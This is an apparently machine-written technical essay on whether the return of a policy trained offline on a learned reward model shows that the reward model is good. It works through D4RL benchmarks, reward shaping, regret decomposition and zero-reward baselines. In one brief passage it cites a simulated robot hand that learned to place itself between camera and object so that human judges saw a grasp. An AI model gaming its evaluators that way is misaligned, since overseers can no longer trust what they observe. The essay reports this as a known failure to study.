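# Judging a learned reward model by the return of a policy trained on it offline

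## The reward-learning pipeline and the score at its end

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from numerical rewards. For a household robot or a car in city traffic, nobody knows how to write a reward formula that captures everything they want. Reward learning replaces the formula with a reward model, which is a function (usually a neural network) that researchers fit to human feedback such as "this clip of behaviour is better than that one".

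One common way to test a reward model is to train a policy (a rule for choosing actions) on its outputs, then measure how well the policy does at the real task. Often the training uses only a fixed set of old recordings, which is called offline reinforcement learning. But Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that on many standard datasets policies do about as well when every reward is set to zero during training.

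### A robot that hops

Hopper is a simulation of a one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling over. The *state* is the robot's situation at one moment, and the *action* is what its motors do next. In the recordings of this robot listed on TensorFlow's catalogue page *d4rl mujoco hopper*, each step holds 11 numbers for the state, 3 for the action, a reward, and a flag that marks whether the episode has ended. The true reward, which defines the task, increases with the robot's forward speed. A fall ends the episode, so the robot can earn no further reward.

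A *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. Let it control the robot for one episode and the result is a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions. The *return* of a trajectory $\tau$ is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

$$R(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps and $\gamma$, the *discount*, is a number between 0 and 1. When $\gamma$ is 0.9, three steps with a reward of 2 each give a return of 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 = 5.42. At 0.99, a more common value, a reward 100 steps away still counts for about 37% of its full value. Because starting positions and actions vary, one trajectory is weak evidence about a policy, so policies are judged by their average return over many episodes, $J(\pi)$.

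### From comparisons to a reward model

The pipeline starts from a dataset $D$ of recorded trajectories with the rewards removed. The experimenter draws pairs of short segments from these trajectories and obtains a label for each pair indicating which segment is better. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) allows only 60 comparisons of 50-step segments. An algorithm selects the comparisons whose answers should be most informative.

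People seldom give the labels in these experiments. Shin and colleagues recruited six participants for a pilot study, but in their main experiments a program always picks the segment with the higher true return. Zhou and Biyik add noise, so that the better segment usually wins but sometimes loses, as it might with a human judge. Simulated labels are easy to produce and repeatable, but they require a true reward, which reward learning is supposed to do without. The benchmark therefore hides the true reward from the reward learner and uses it to label the comparisons and to grade the policy at the end.

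The usual way to turn labels into a reward model is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Let $\hat r$ be the reward model and $\hat R(\sigma)$ the sum of its outputs over a segment $\sigma$. The probability that the first segment wins is

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2)=\frac{\exp \hat R(\sigma_1)}{\exp \hat R(\sigma_1)+\exp \hat R(\sigma_2)}=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(\hat R(\sigma_2)-\hat R(\sigma_1)\big)}$$

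Suppose, for simplicity, that segments last three steps. In the first segment the robot hops forward, and the half-trained reward model outputs 0.5, 1.5 and 2.0, which sum to 4.0. In the second it sways on the spot, and the model outputs 1.0 at each step, for a sum of 3.0. The difference is 1, so the formula gives the hop a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.73. If the label favours the hop, the loss on this pair is $-\ln 0.73 = 0.31$. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total loss over all pairs. If the sums move to 4.5 and 2.5, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If the label had favoured the swaying, the original loss would have been 1.31, and training would have pushed the swaying's sum up relative to the hop's.

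Zhou and Biyik also multiply both sums by a temperature $\beta$, which expresses how reliable the judge is. With $\beta = 2$, the probability for the original pair rises from 0.73 to 0.88. The sums affect the probability only through their difference. Adding 10 to the reward of every step changes the totals to 34 and 33 but leaves the original probability at 0.73, so comparisons between segments of equal length cannot determine where zero lies on the reward scale.

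In the next step, relabelling, the reward model assigns a reward to every recorded transition in $D$, including the great majority that appeared in no comparison. In one maze task of Shin and colleagues, a reward model trained on 15 comparisons labelled a million transitions. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reward model is optimised for comparing trajectories but then used to train an agent, and that this mismatch can lead to worse policies.

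### Learning from recordings alone

An offline algorithm now trains a policy on the relabelled data. If it overrates a violent kick of the leg, it cannot try the kick, see the robot fall and lower its estimate, as a learner with access to the simulator would. Many algorithms use a Q-function, $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$. The standard update moves $Q(s,a)$ towards $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$, where $s'$ is the next state. The maximum runs over all actions, including those absent from the data, for which the network can only extrapolate. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* that this often leads to overestimation, because the maximum selects guesses that are too high. The update then carries the inflated values into the estimates for earlier states.

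The main defence is *pessimism*, which means assigning low value to whatever the data does not cover. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, introduce it with a choice between actions of unknown average reward. Suppose the data contains 1,000 trials of one action, averaging 1.0, and two trials of another, averaging 1.5. A learner that compares the averages picks the second action, based on two trials that may have been lucky. A pessimistic learner puts a confidence interval around each average and compares the lower ends. If these are 0.9 and 0.2, it picks the first action. Provided the intervals are valid, the chosen action is worse than the best one by at most the difference between the best action's true average and its lower bound. So the learner does well whenever the data covers a good action thoroughly, even if it covers the others poorly.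 For the robot, pessimism favours policies that stay within the *data support*, the set of state and action pairs that the dataset covers.

*Behaviour cloning* avoids the problem by ignoring rewards. It trains the policy to output the recorded action in each recorded state, as one trains a classifier on labelled pictures. A cloned hopper should move about as well as the robot in the recordings, or somewhat worse, since a small error can put it in a state the recordings do not contain, where it is likely to make another. Cloning is the natural baseline for any offline method because its performance does not depend on rewards.

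Three offline algorithms recur in the experiments on reward models. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) copies recorded actions as behavior cloning does, but weights each by $\exp(\beta A)$, where $A$ is the action's estimated advantage over the average in its state and $\beta$ sets how strongly the advantage counts. Implicit Q-learning (IQL; Kostrikov and colleagues) estimates the value of the best recorded actions without evaluating unrecorded ones, then extracts a policy by the same weighted copying. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) trains its Q-function to give low values to actions outside the data and trains a policy to choose actions with high Q-values.

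### The D4RL datasets and the normalised score

Most of the recordings come from D4RL, a collection of tasks and datasets that Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) released as a common benchmark for offline learning. Each task pairs a dataset, typically of a million steps, with a simulator for testing the finished policy. Fu and colleagues chose simulated tasks because testing a policy on a real system is hard to standardise and methods that estimate its return from old data were not yet reliable enough. The datasets for Hopper and two other walking robots, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, are graded by the skill of the policies that produced them.

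| Grade | What the dataset contains |
|---|---|
| random | behaviour of a policy with random initial weights |
| medium | behaviour of a policy whose training stopped early |
| medium-replay | everything the learner recorded on its way to the medium level |
| medium-expert | expert and weaker behaviour in equal parts |
| expert | behaviour of a fully trained policy |

Other D4RL tasks use different kinds of data. In the Maze2D datasets, a ball travels between randomly chosen goals, so the recorded movements aren't all directed at one goal. In the Adroit tasks, a simulated hand twirls a pen, opens a door, hammers a nail or moves a ball, and some of the datasets contain only 25 human demonstrations.

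Raw returns differ widely between tasks, so D4RL rescales them:

$$\text{score}=100\times\frac{\text{return}-\text{random return}}{\text{expert return}-\text{random return}}$$

A score of 0 corresponds to the average return of an agent that acts at random, and a score of 100 to that of an expert. For the walking robots, the expert is a policy trained with full access to the simulator. If the random agent's average return were 20 and the expert's were 3,220, a policy with a return of 1,620 would score 50. According to D4RL's code documentation, the score is calculated from the undiscounted sum of an episode's rewards, so the discount affects training but not this calculation.

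Papers on reward learning do not all use this scale. Shin and colleagues set 100 at the return that the same offline algorithm reaches with the true rewards, which can be low. With true rewards, AWR got a return of 11.0 from the random HalfCheetah data and 4,096.0 from the medium data, and both count as 100 on their scale. A score near 100 therefore means that the learned reward worked about as well as the true reward, even if the robot runs poorly.

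Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) write in *Minari* that D4RL remains the default benchmark for offline learning. They have regenerated its tasks on maintained software and recorded new datasets for the walking robots using stronger experts. On HalfCheetah, their expert earns 1.34 times the return of D4RL's, so scores from the two collections are not comparable.

### Three inputs and one number

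The last step of the pipeline is to run the trained policy in the simulator and add up the true reward. Zhou and Biyik, who train with IQL for a million steps, run five test episodes after every 50,000. The reward model takes no part in this step. Write $A$ for the offline algorithm, and $A(D,\hat r)$ for the policy it produces from the dataset $D$ relabelled with the reward model $\hat r$. The final score is then

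$$J(A(D,\hat r))$$

where $J$ is the true return, discounted or not as the benchmark prescribes. The benchmark fixes $J$. The score depends on three inputs, the dataset, the algorithm and the reward model, and the dataset enters twice, since the segments that trained $\hat r$ usually come from it as well.

The other two inputs, the dataset and the algorithm $A$, can each change the score a lot on their own. Younis and colleagues tested several algorithms with the true rewards, so errors in a reward model could not affect their results. On the door-opening task, IQL scored 9.8 with the human demonstrations and 106.1 with the expert data. Averaged over the three pen-twirling datasets, IQL scored 86.9 and CQL 22.8. These are means over three seeds, with settings that Younis and colleagues took from an existing library and did not retune, so some of the gap between algorithms may be due to tuning.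 But tuning is part of $A$, so a gap it causes is still a problem for anyone judging a reward model by this score. On the new Hopper datasets, the choice of algorithm made almost no difference. CQL averaged 94.5, IQL 94.8, and behaviour cloning, which does not use rewards, 95.4.

Researchers commonly credit the score to $\hat r$ alone. Zhou and Biyik find that policies trained on their learned rewards perform on par with, or slightly below, a policy trained on the true rewards, and conclude that their method is "capable of producing reward models suitable for policy optimization". They use the same dataset and algorithm for both, which is the right precaution if one reward model scores higher than another. But this precaution can't explain a tie, because a dataset and algorithm that produce a good hopper policy from almost any rewards would also produce a tie.

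The practice derives from what Kaufmann and colleagues call the "rollout method" for evaluating learned rewards, which finds an optimal policy for the learned reward function $\hat r$ and measures its value under the true one. If the policy is truly optimal, the result depends on the reward function and the environment, not on a dataset. An offline algorithm instead returns the best policy it could find for $\hat r$ while staying close to the dataset $D$, so how much of the score is attributable to $\hat r$ depends on how much choice of policy $D$ allowed.

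## What must hold for policy return to measure a reward model

Suppose a policy trained on a reward model's outputs scores 95 on Hopper. Whether this score shows that the reward model is good depends on what "good" means, and on facts about the dataset and the algorithm that can't be inferred from the score.

### Three meanings of "good"

A reward model can be good at prediction, at ranking or at training.

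- Prediction: for pairs of segments outside its training data, it gives a high probability to the judge's choice. The usual measure is the held-out preference likelihood.
- Ranking: whenever one policy has a higher true return than another, it also has a higher return under the reward model.
- Training: a given algorithm, run on a given dataset relabelled with the reward model, produces a policy with a high true return.

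Policy return directly measures how well a reward model works for training a policy, but it is at best indirect evidence of how well the model predicts or ranks. Zhou and Biyik test both prediction and training, and the five learning methods they compare differ in held-out likelihood but produce policies that converge to similar returns.

Ranking reward models by policy return requires more than their agreement with the true reward on the best policy. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, describe an agent that can reach three states. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first and C second. The agent goes to A, so its return is perfect. If A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst of the three. In offline learning, this can happen without any change in the environment, because a pessimistic learner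 will choose C over B if no recorded trajectory reaches A. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, suggest preserving the order of all policies because practical algorithms often fail to find the best one.

### Different numbers, same best policy

It might seem simpler to forget about policies and check the reward model's outputs against the true rewards, one transition at a time. The trouble is that very different numbers can define the same task. Gleave and colleagues call two reward functions $R$ and $R'$ equivalent if

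$$R'(s,a,s')=\lambda R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

for some positive number $\lambda$ and some bounded function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential. The factor $\lambda$ changes the scale. The two terms with $\Phi$ are known as *potential-based shaping*. Equivalent reward functions have the same optimal policies, whatever the environment's dynamics.

Suppose a world has two states, A and B, and the agent can stay or switch at each step. The true reward is 1 for each step that ends in B and 0 for each step that ends in A. Let $\lambda = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\Phi(A) = 0$ and $\Phi(B) = 10$.

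| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 |
| A to B | 1 | 1 + 9 − 0 = 10 |
| B to B | 1 | 1 + 9 − 10 = 0 |
| B to A | 0 | 0 + 0 − 10 = −10 |

The best policy is still to go to B and stay there, even though three of the four numbers have changed and staying in B now earns nothing. From A, that policy earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 under the true reward and 10 + 0 + 0 + … = 10 under the shaped one. From B, staying earns 10 under the true reward and 0 under the shaped one, while moving to A and staying there earns 0 and −10. Shaping lowers every return from B by 10, so the order of the policies does not change. In general, shaping adds $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$ to the return over $T$ steps. The first term goes to zero as $T$ grows, and the second depends only on the starting state, which does not depend on the policy.

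Shaping does change predicted preferences. Under the true reward, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability of 0.73 that one step of staying in B is preferred to one step of staying in A. Under the shaped reward, both steps earn 0, so the probability is 0.5. A reward model with the shaped values would therefore do poorly on held-out comparisons of short segments, even though it would define the right policy. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that unlimited noisy comparisons of segments of every length determine the reward of every possible transition, so such comparisons can distinguish the true reward from a shaped one.

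Numerical distance also fails when two reward functions are close but rank policies in opposite orders. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a reward function multiplied by a tiny positive number and the same function multiplied by a tiny negative number. With factors of 0.001 and −0.001, the two outputs never differ by more than 0.002 times the largest reward.

Shaping requires the potential to be zero in terminal states. Adding a constant to every reward is therefore harmless in an endless task, but it can change the best policy in Hopper, where episodes end when the robot falls. A bonus of 10 per step makes staying upright more valuable, and a penalty of 10 per step can make an early fall the best plan. Comparisons between segments of equal length cannot detect such a constant, so two reward models with identical held-out likelihoods could train very different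 policies.

The other complication is that offline algorithms are not exact optimisers. AWR, for example, weights actions by $\exp(\beta A)$, so multiplying the rewards by ten multiplies every advantage $A$ by ten, which has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by ten. Unless the implementation rescales rewards, two equivalent reward models can therefore produce different policies and different scores.

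### Five premises

An argument from a policy's return to the quality of the reward model behind it relies on five premises.

- *Sensitivity*: the algorithm's output depends on the reward. A high score counts in a reward model's favour only if a poor reward model would have scored lower.
- *Order*: better reward models give better policies. Sensitivity does not guarantee this, because a change in the labels can alter the policy without improving it.
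- *Resolution*: the differences in return exceed the noise. Zhou and Biyik train with five random seeds. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 8 points, the difference between two five-seed averages has a standard error of about 5 points, and a real gap of 4 points will usually go unnoticed.
- *Attribution*: when the policy does badly, the fault lies with the reward model and not with the optimiser or the data.
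- *Transfer*: the verdict would be the same with another dataset or another algorithm.

Not every conclusion needs all five conditions. Inferring from tied returns that two reward models are equally good relies mainly on sensitivity and resolution. Rejecting a reward model because its policy failed requires attribution. Calling a reward model good without naming the dataset and algorithm requires transfer.

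Researchers already consider sensitivity to the reward when choosing benchmarks. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), which proposes a method for offline learning from preferences, evaluates it mainly on the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated tasks. The stated reason is to avoid D4RL's "survival instinct" issue, the tendency of pessimistic learners to stay within the data whatever the rewards. The Control Suite datasets come from exploration without a task reward.

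Attribution and transfer can fail even in a very small problem. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) constructs a problem with four actions and no sequence of states, in which the learner fits a reward model to comparisons by maximum likelihood. The greedy policy, which picks the action with the highest estimated reward, has an expected regret of at least 0.1, however many comparisons the learner collects. A pessimistic policy based on the same estimate has a regret that shrinks towards zero roughly as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. An evaluator using the greedy policy would therefore reject a fitted reward model that an evaluator using the pessimistic policy would accept.

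### Where regret comes from

The regret of a policy is the best policy's true return minus its own. Write $\pi^*$ for the best policy under the true reward, $\hat\pi$ for the learned policy, $J$ for true return and $\hat J$ for return under the reward model. Adding and subtracting $\hat J(\pi^*)$ and $\hat J(\hat\pi)$ gives

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\underbrace{J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)}_{\text{reward error along the best policy}}+\underbrace{\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{optimisation error}}+\underbrace{\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{reward error along the learned policy}}$$

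Each reward error is the difference between true and learned rewards, summed over a trajectory and averaged over the trajectories of one policy, so errors on transitions that neither policy visits are not counted. The optimisation error is positive if the reward model assigns the algorithm's policy a lower return than the best policy, $\pi^*$, and negative if it assigns a higher one. In offline learning, the error can be positive because the data lack what the algorithm needs to learn a better policy.

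Terms of opposite sign can cancel. Suppose the best policy has a true return of 100 and the learned policy has a true return of 95, so the regret is 5. Four quite different reward models could give this result.

| Reward model | $\hat J(\pi^*)$ | $\hat J(\hat\pi)$ | Error along best policy | Optimisation error | Error along learned policy | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| accurate for both policies | 100 | 95 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
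| too low for the best policy | 60 | 95 | 40 | −35 | 0 | 5 |
| too low for both | 70 | 50 | 30 | 20 | −45 | 5 |
| zero everywhere | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | −95 | 5 |

The all-zero reward model contains no information about the task, yet its two large errors almost cancel because the algorithm found a good policy for some other reason. The model in the third row has a low regret, but a stronger optimiser could change that. If it finds a policy with a predicted return of 90 under this model but a true return of only 20, the three terms become 30, −20 and 70, and the regret rises from 5 to 80 with no change to the reward model.

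Unlike the total, the individual terms depend on the scale of the reward model's outputs. If the outputs are ten times the true reward, the reward errors will be large even if the model ranks every policy correctly. The terms can therefore be read as sizes of error only after the outputs are put on the true reward's scale.

Theorists use the same kind of decomposition to prove that methods work. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) derives a bound that depends separately on the learned reward's quality under the learned policy and under a comparison policy. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) goes further by using pessimism. Its learner estimates the rewards and the environment's dynamics, takes the most pessimistic plausible version of each, and picks the policy with the highest value under them. This pessimistic estimate does not exceed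 the learned policy's true value, so the error along that policy cannot add to the regret. The optimisation error cannot add to it either, because the learner picks the highest-valued policy. The resulting bound has one term for the rewards and one for the dynamics, both measured along the best policy.

These results show that regret is low if the reward model is accurate in the right places. Evaluation by return relies on the converse, that low regret implies an accurate reward model. The theorems do not prove this, and the all-zero row of the table is a counterexample.

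### The case for judging by return

Return is a strong candidate for the right measure because most people who train a reward model want a policy that works. Zhu and colleagues judge their estimated rewards by the performance of the resulting policy for this reason. Return also weighs errors by their effect on behaviour. A reward model for Hopper may be very wrong about a posture that no sensible policy reaches, and measuring its average error over all possible postures would penalise it for a mistake that has no practical effect.

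Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, describe a reward model that was wrong but still produced good policies. They trained it in a small grid world where the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal square. They then edited the input images and showed that the model had learned to output 0 if a goal was visible anywhere and 1 if none was. This rule matches the true reward in the training environment because the agent covers the goal when it arrives. They then added a second goal, so that one always remained visible. The model's outputs were now wrong, around 0 at a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, but policies trained on them did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward. The wrong rule did little harm for anyone who only needs a policy for these two environments. But Michaud and colleagues note that if some object in the grid removed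 all the goals, the reward model would favour going to that object.

Training a policy can also expose faults that a fixed test set misses. Skalse and colleagues argue in *STARC* that a test set shows only that a reward model is accurate on one distribution of data, and optimising the reward shifts that distribution. Gleave and colleagues built a reward function to exploit this. In a maze where a point mass has to get around a wall to a goal, their "Mirage" reward matches the true reward except near one distant spot, where it is higher than at the goal. EPIC, the reward distance they propose, was close to zero between Mirage and the true reward on transitions from an expert policy. But policies trained on Mirage had an average true return of −30.4, against −5.2 for policies trained on the true reward.

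Offline evaluation loses much of this advantage. The policies in the maze learned by interacting with the simulator, so they could discover the distant spot. If a fixed dataset contains no transitions near that spot, relabelling the data with Mirage produces the same labels as relabelling it with the true reward, so the offline algorithm cannot distinguish the two rewards.

### The case against it

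Gleave and colleagues raise three objections to the rollout method. Training a policy often takes a lot of compute. The method gives false negatives when the reward is right but the algorithm fails to optimise it. It also gives false positives when a wrong reward happens to produce the right behaviour in the test environment, as in the example with states A, B and C. Their second example of a false positive is a three-by-three grid. Two reward functions have the same best route when moves always succeed, so rollouts in that grid do not reveal the difference between them. When the agent may slip, the best policy for one of them takes a detour to avoid falling off a cliff.

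Maze experiments by Gleave and colleagues also show how much the verdict on a reward model can depend on which policy the evaluator examines. They tested two versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a method that learns a reward function and a policy together from demonstrations. The policies learned alongside the rewards had average returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as training on the true reward. New policies trained from scratch on the same two reward functions averaged −27.3 and −30.7. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable on the transitions the original policies took, but not on the others that a new policy tries while learning. A poor policy optimiser is a less likely explanation, since new policies trained on a reward model learned from preferences reached −5.6 in the same maze.

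Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, repeat the objection that the method does not separate faults in the reward from faults in the policy search. They add the practical objection that running an experimental policy to evaluate it may be too dangerous in driving or medicine.

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that nobody knows how much the result depends on the algorithm, network architecture, computation and other training settings, or which of these matters most. They class the problem as tractable, meaning that researchers could address it with better methods, without abandoning the approach.

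Casper and colleagues raise a further objection for cases where no true reward is available. People then judge the final policy, and people also supplied the labels that trained the reward model, so the same mistakes can enter both. They describe an experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp an object, and the judges saw only flat images. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping. Judges watching the finished policy through the same camera would probably have approved of it. A benchmark with a hidden true reward avoids this problem because the final score does not depend on human judgment.

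## Removing the reward: what zero and constant labels reveal

Sensitivity is the easiest of the five premises to test. This can be done by training the same algorithm on the same dataset twice, once with the true rewards and once with labels that carry no information about the task, and comparing the returns.

Shin, Brown and Dragan ran this test because they needed tasks for comparing ways of learning rewards. They first published the results in a 2021 workshop paper, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*. The 2023 journal paper reports the same returns but summarises them with a different formula.

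### Seventeen tasks without their rewards

The 17 tasks come from D4RL. Ten use the HalfCheetah and Hopper datasets, and two use mazes. In two traffic tasks, a program controls some of the cars to keep the others moving, and in three kitchen tasks, a robot arm handles objects such as a kettle and a microwave. Shin and colleagues trained AWR on each dataset with the true rewards, with every reward set to zero, and with every reward set to a constant, the dataset's average true reward. The returns below are calculated with the true rewards and averaged over three seeds.

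| Dataset | Random policy | Zero | Constant | True reward | Degradation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze2d-umaze | 49.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 104.4 | 87.3 |
| maze2d-medium | 44.8 | 34.5 | 30.5 | 134.6 | 86.3 |
| flow-merge-random | 117.0 | 85.6 | 85.2 | 160.3 | 57.7 |
| flow-ring-random | −166.2 | −44.3 | −42.9 | −42.5 | 0.3 |
| halfcheetah-random | −285.8 | −48.3 | −49.4 | 11.0 | 20.0 |
| halfcheetah-medium | −285.8 | 3898.3 | 3984.4 | 4096.0 | 2.5 |
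| halfcheetah-medium-replay | −285.8 | 3830.2 | 3934.7 | 4138.2 | 4.6 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | −285.8 | 560.5 | 401.7 | 669.9 | 11.4 |
| halfcheetah-expert | −285.8 | 493.1 | 511.1 | 467.8 | 0.0 |
| hopper-random | 18.3 | 29.1 | 129.8 | 123.3 | 0.0 |
| hopper-medium | 18.3 | 963.6 | 1192.8 | 1152.1 | 0.0 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 18.3 | 954.6 | 1127.4 | 1045.6 | 0.0 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 18.3 | 587.3 | 615.8 | 623 | 1.2 |
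| hopper-expert | 18.3 | 427.6 | 617.2 | 571.7 | 0.0 |
| kitchen-complete | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 25.0 |
| kitchen-mixed | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 16.7 |
| kitchen-partial | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The heading "RANDOM" in Shin and colleagues' table refers to a policy that acts at random, not one trained on random labels. Its HalfCheetah return is −285.8 for all five datasets and again in an appendix that repeats the test with three other algorithms. Policies trained on random labels would have earned different returns each time. The value is also close to D4RL's reference return for a random HalfCheetah policy, which *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as −280.18. The experiment therefore covers zero and constant labels, but not random ones.

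The last column is the degradation percentage. Write $G$ for the return with true rewards, and $C$, $Z$ and $P$ for the returns of the constant, the zeros and the random policy. Then

$$\text{degradation}=100\times\frac{\max\big(G-\max(C,Z,P),\;0\big)}{G-\min(C,Z,P)}$$

On halfcheetah-medium, the constant is the best of the three alternatives, at 111.6 below the true reward (4096.0 − 3984.4), and the random policy is the worst, at 4381.8 below. The smallest gap is 2.5% of the largest. On maze2d-medium, the random policy is the best alternative, at 89.8 below the true reward, and the constant is the worst, at 104.1 below. There, the smallest gap is 86.3% of the largest.

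If the three alternatives earn about the same return, the formula gives a ratio close to 100% however small the loss is. For example, a true-reward return of 101 against three alternatives at 100 would count as total degradation. The percentage is therefore more useful for identifying datasets where trivial labels do no harm than for measuring how much harm they do elsewhere.

For their later experiments, Shin and colleagues kept the five tasks with a degradation above 20%: both mazes, the merging traffic, kitchen-complete and halfcheetah-random. Halfcheetah-random is borderline, at 19.98% before rounding. Its returns of 11.0 with true rewards and −48.3 with zeros are also nearly the same on D4RL's scale, at 2.3 and 1.9. Shin and colleagues selected the same five tasks in the workshop version, where they divided the loss by the size of $G$ and set the threshold at 25%. That formula gives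 2.7% for halfcheetah-medium and 66.7% for maze2d-medium, but 539.1% for halfcheetah-random, because its $G$ is only 11.0.

The printed kitchen returns don't match the printed percentages. On kitchen-complete, the policies trained with the true reward and with zero rewards both earned 0.3, so the degradation should be 0%, but it is printed as 25%. Rounding could explain this, since returns of 0.34 and 0.255 would both print as 0.3 and give 25%. Rounding can't explain kitchen-mixed, where the constant reward earned 0.5 and the true reward 0.3, so the degradation should be zero however the returns were rounded. The 0.5 may be a misprint. The kitchen results are too uncertain to support a conclusion either way.

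### Trivial labels on the same scale as learned rewards

These returns can be compared more directly with the scores of actual reward models. Shin and colleagues compared five variants of reward learning, which differ in how they pick the comparisons to be labelled. One picks at random, and the others use two measures of how informative an answer would be, each computed in two ways. They report scores on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the policy trained with true rewards gets 100. The returns from trivial labels can be converted to the same scale. For zeros on halfcheetah-medium, this gives (3898.3 + 285.8) / (4096.0 + 285.8) = 95%.

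| Dataset | Constant | Zero | Five learned rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium | 97 | 95 | 94 to 103 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 99 | 94 | 81 to 90 |
| hopper-medium | 104 | 83 | 89 to 94 |
| hopper-random | 106 | 10 | 65 to 87 |
| halfcheetah-random | 80 | 80 | 84 to 114 |
| maze2d-umaze | 13 | 10 | 61 to 94 |
| maze2d-medium | −16 | −11 | 44 to 86 |
| flow-merge-random | −73 | −73 | 84 to 110 |

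On halfcheetah-medium, the high scores in the last column are weak evidence that the five methods nearly recovered the true reward, because zeros score 95, higher than one of the five. On hopper-medium-expert, both trivial labels beat every learned reward. On maze2d-medium, a policy trained on zeros scores below a random one, and the lowest of the five learned rewards scores 55 points above zeros, so a score of 86 there is good evidence that the reward model contains information about the task.

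The two datasets also differ in how well they can distinguish between reward models. Suppose one model closes the whole gap between zero labels and true rewards, and another closes half of it. Their scores would differ by about 2.3 points on halfcheetah-medium and about 56 on maze2d-medium. With three seeds each, the standard error of that difference is 0.82 times the standard deviation between seeds. For the difference to be twice its standard error, the standard deviation could be at most 1.4 points on halfcheetah-medium and 34 on maze2d-medium. Shin and colleagues do not report the spread for these scores, but a standard deviation of 1.4 points would be unusually small for reinforcement learning.

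Even on maze2d-medium, three seeds are few. An appendix gives the same comparison as interquartile means, which with three seeds give the middle score four times the weight of each of the others. Under this average, the method that picks its comparisons at random rises from 71.6 to 90.6, and the best method, which picks the pairs on which an ensemble of networks disagrees most, rises from 86.4 to 91.4. Its lead shrinks from 15 points to less than one. If both tables describe the same runs on the same scale, one seed of the random method scored −4 or lower while the other two scored about 110 or more, so one failed run produced most of the apparent difference between the methods.

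A dataset can also be sensitive without ranking reward models by how well they predict. On held-out pairs from maze2d-medium, the random method's reward model agreed with the preference label 69% of the time, the lowest of the five, yet the policies trained on it had the second-highest average return. The most accurate model, at 82%, ranked third by return. With so few seeds, this could be chance.

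Because trivial labels score low on maze2d-medium, the small human study there is more informative too. Policies trained on the pooled answers of the six participants earned up to 122.6, compared with 134.6 with true rewards and 34.5 with zeros, so the answers must have contained a good deal of information about where the goal was. The same result on halfcheetah-medium would have shown almost nothing about the participants' answers.

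### How much of the insensitivity is weak training

A policy trained on true rewards and one trained on zero or constant rewards can tie either because the data leads to good behaviour under any labels or because the algorithm learned badly in both cases. On halfcheetah-expert, AWR earned 467.8 with true rewards and 493.1 with zeros. Shin and colleagues write that with expert-only data a trivial reward often leads to expert performance, but both of these returns are far below the expert reference of 12,135 and correspond to D4RL scores of about 6. *Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning Evaluation Methodologies* (2022) reports an average score of 87.91 for the recorded behaviour, and a policy that copied the recordings well should have come much closer to that.

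The original D4RL results from Fu and colleagues provide a rough check. Zero rewards turn AWR into behaviour cloning, so the difference between AWR and cloning in those results should resemble the difference between training AWR on true labels and on zero labels.

| Dataset | AWR, Fu | Cloning, Fu | AWR with true reward, Shin | AWR with zeros, Shin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium | 4366.1 | 4196.4 | 4096.0 | 3898.3 |
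| hopper-medium | 1149.5 | 923.5 | 1152.1 | 963.6 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 6267.3 | 4169.4 | 669.9 | 560.5 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 862.0 | 3621.2 | 623 | 587.3 |

On the two medium datasets the two groups' results agree closely, so the near-tie on halfcheetah-medium looks real. On halfcheetah-medium-expert they disagree. Fu and colleagues' AWR policy earned nine times as much as Shin and colleagues' and beat cloning by half. With cloning in place of the zeros, the degradation formula gives about 32% for Fu and colleagues' returns, which is above the threshold. A better-trained AWR might well have put this dataset among those where the reward matters.

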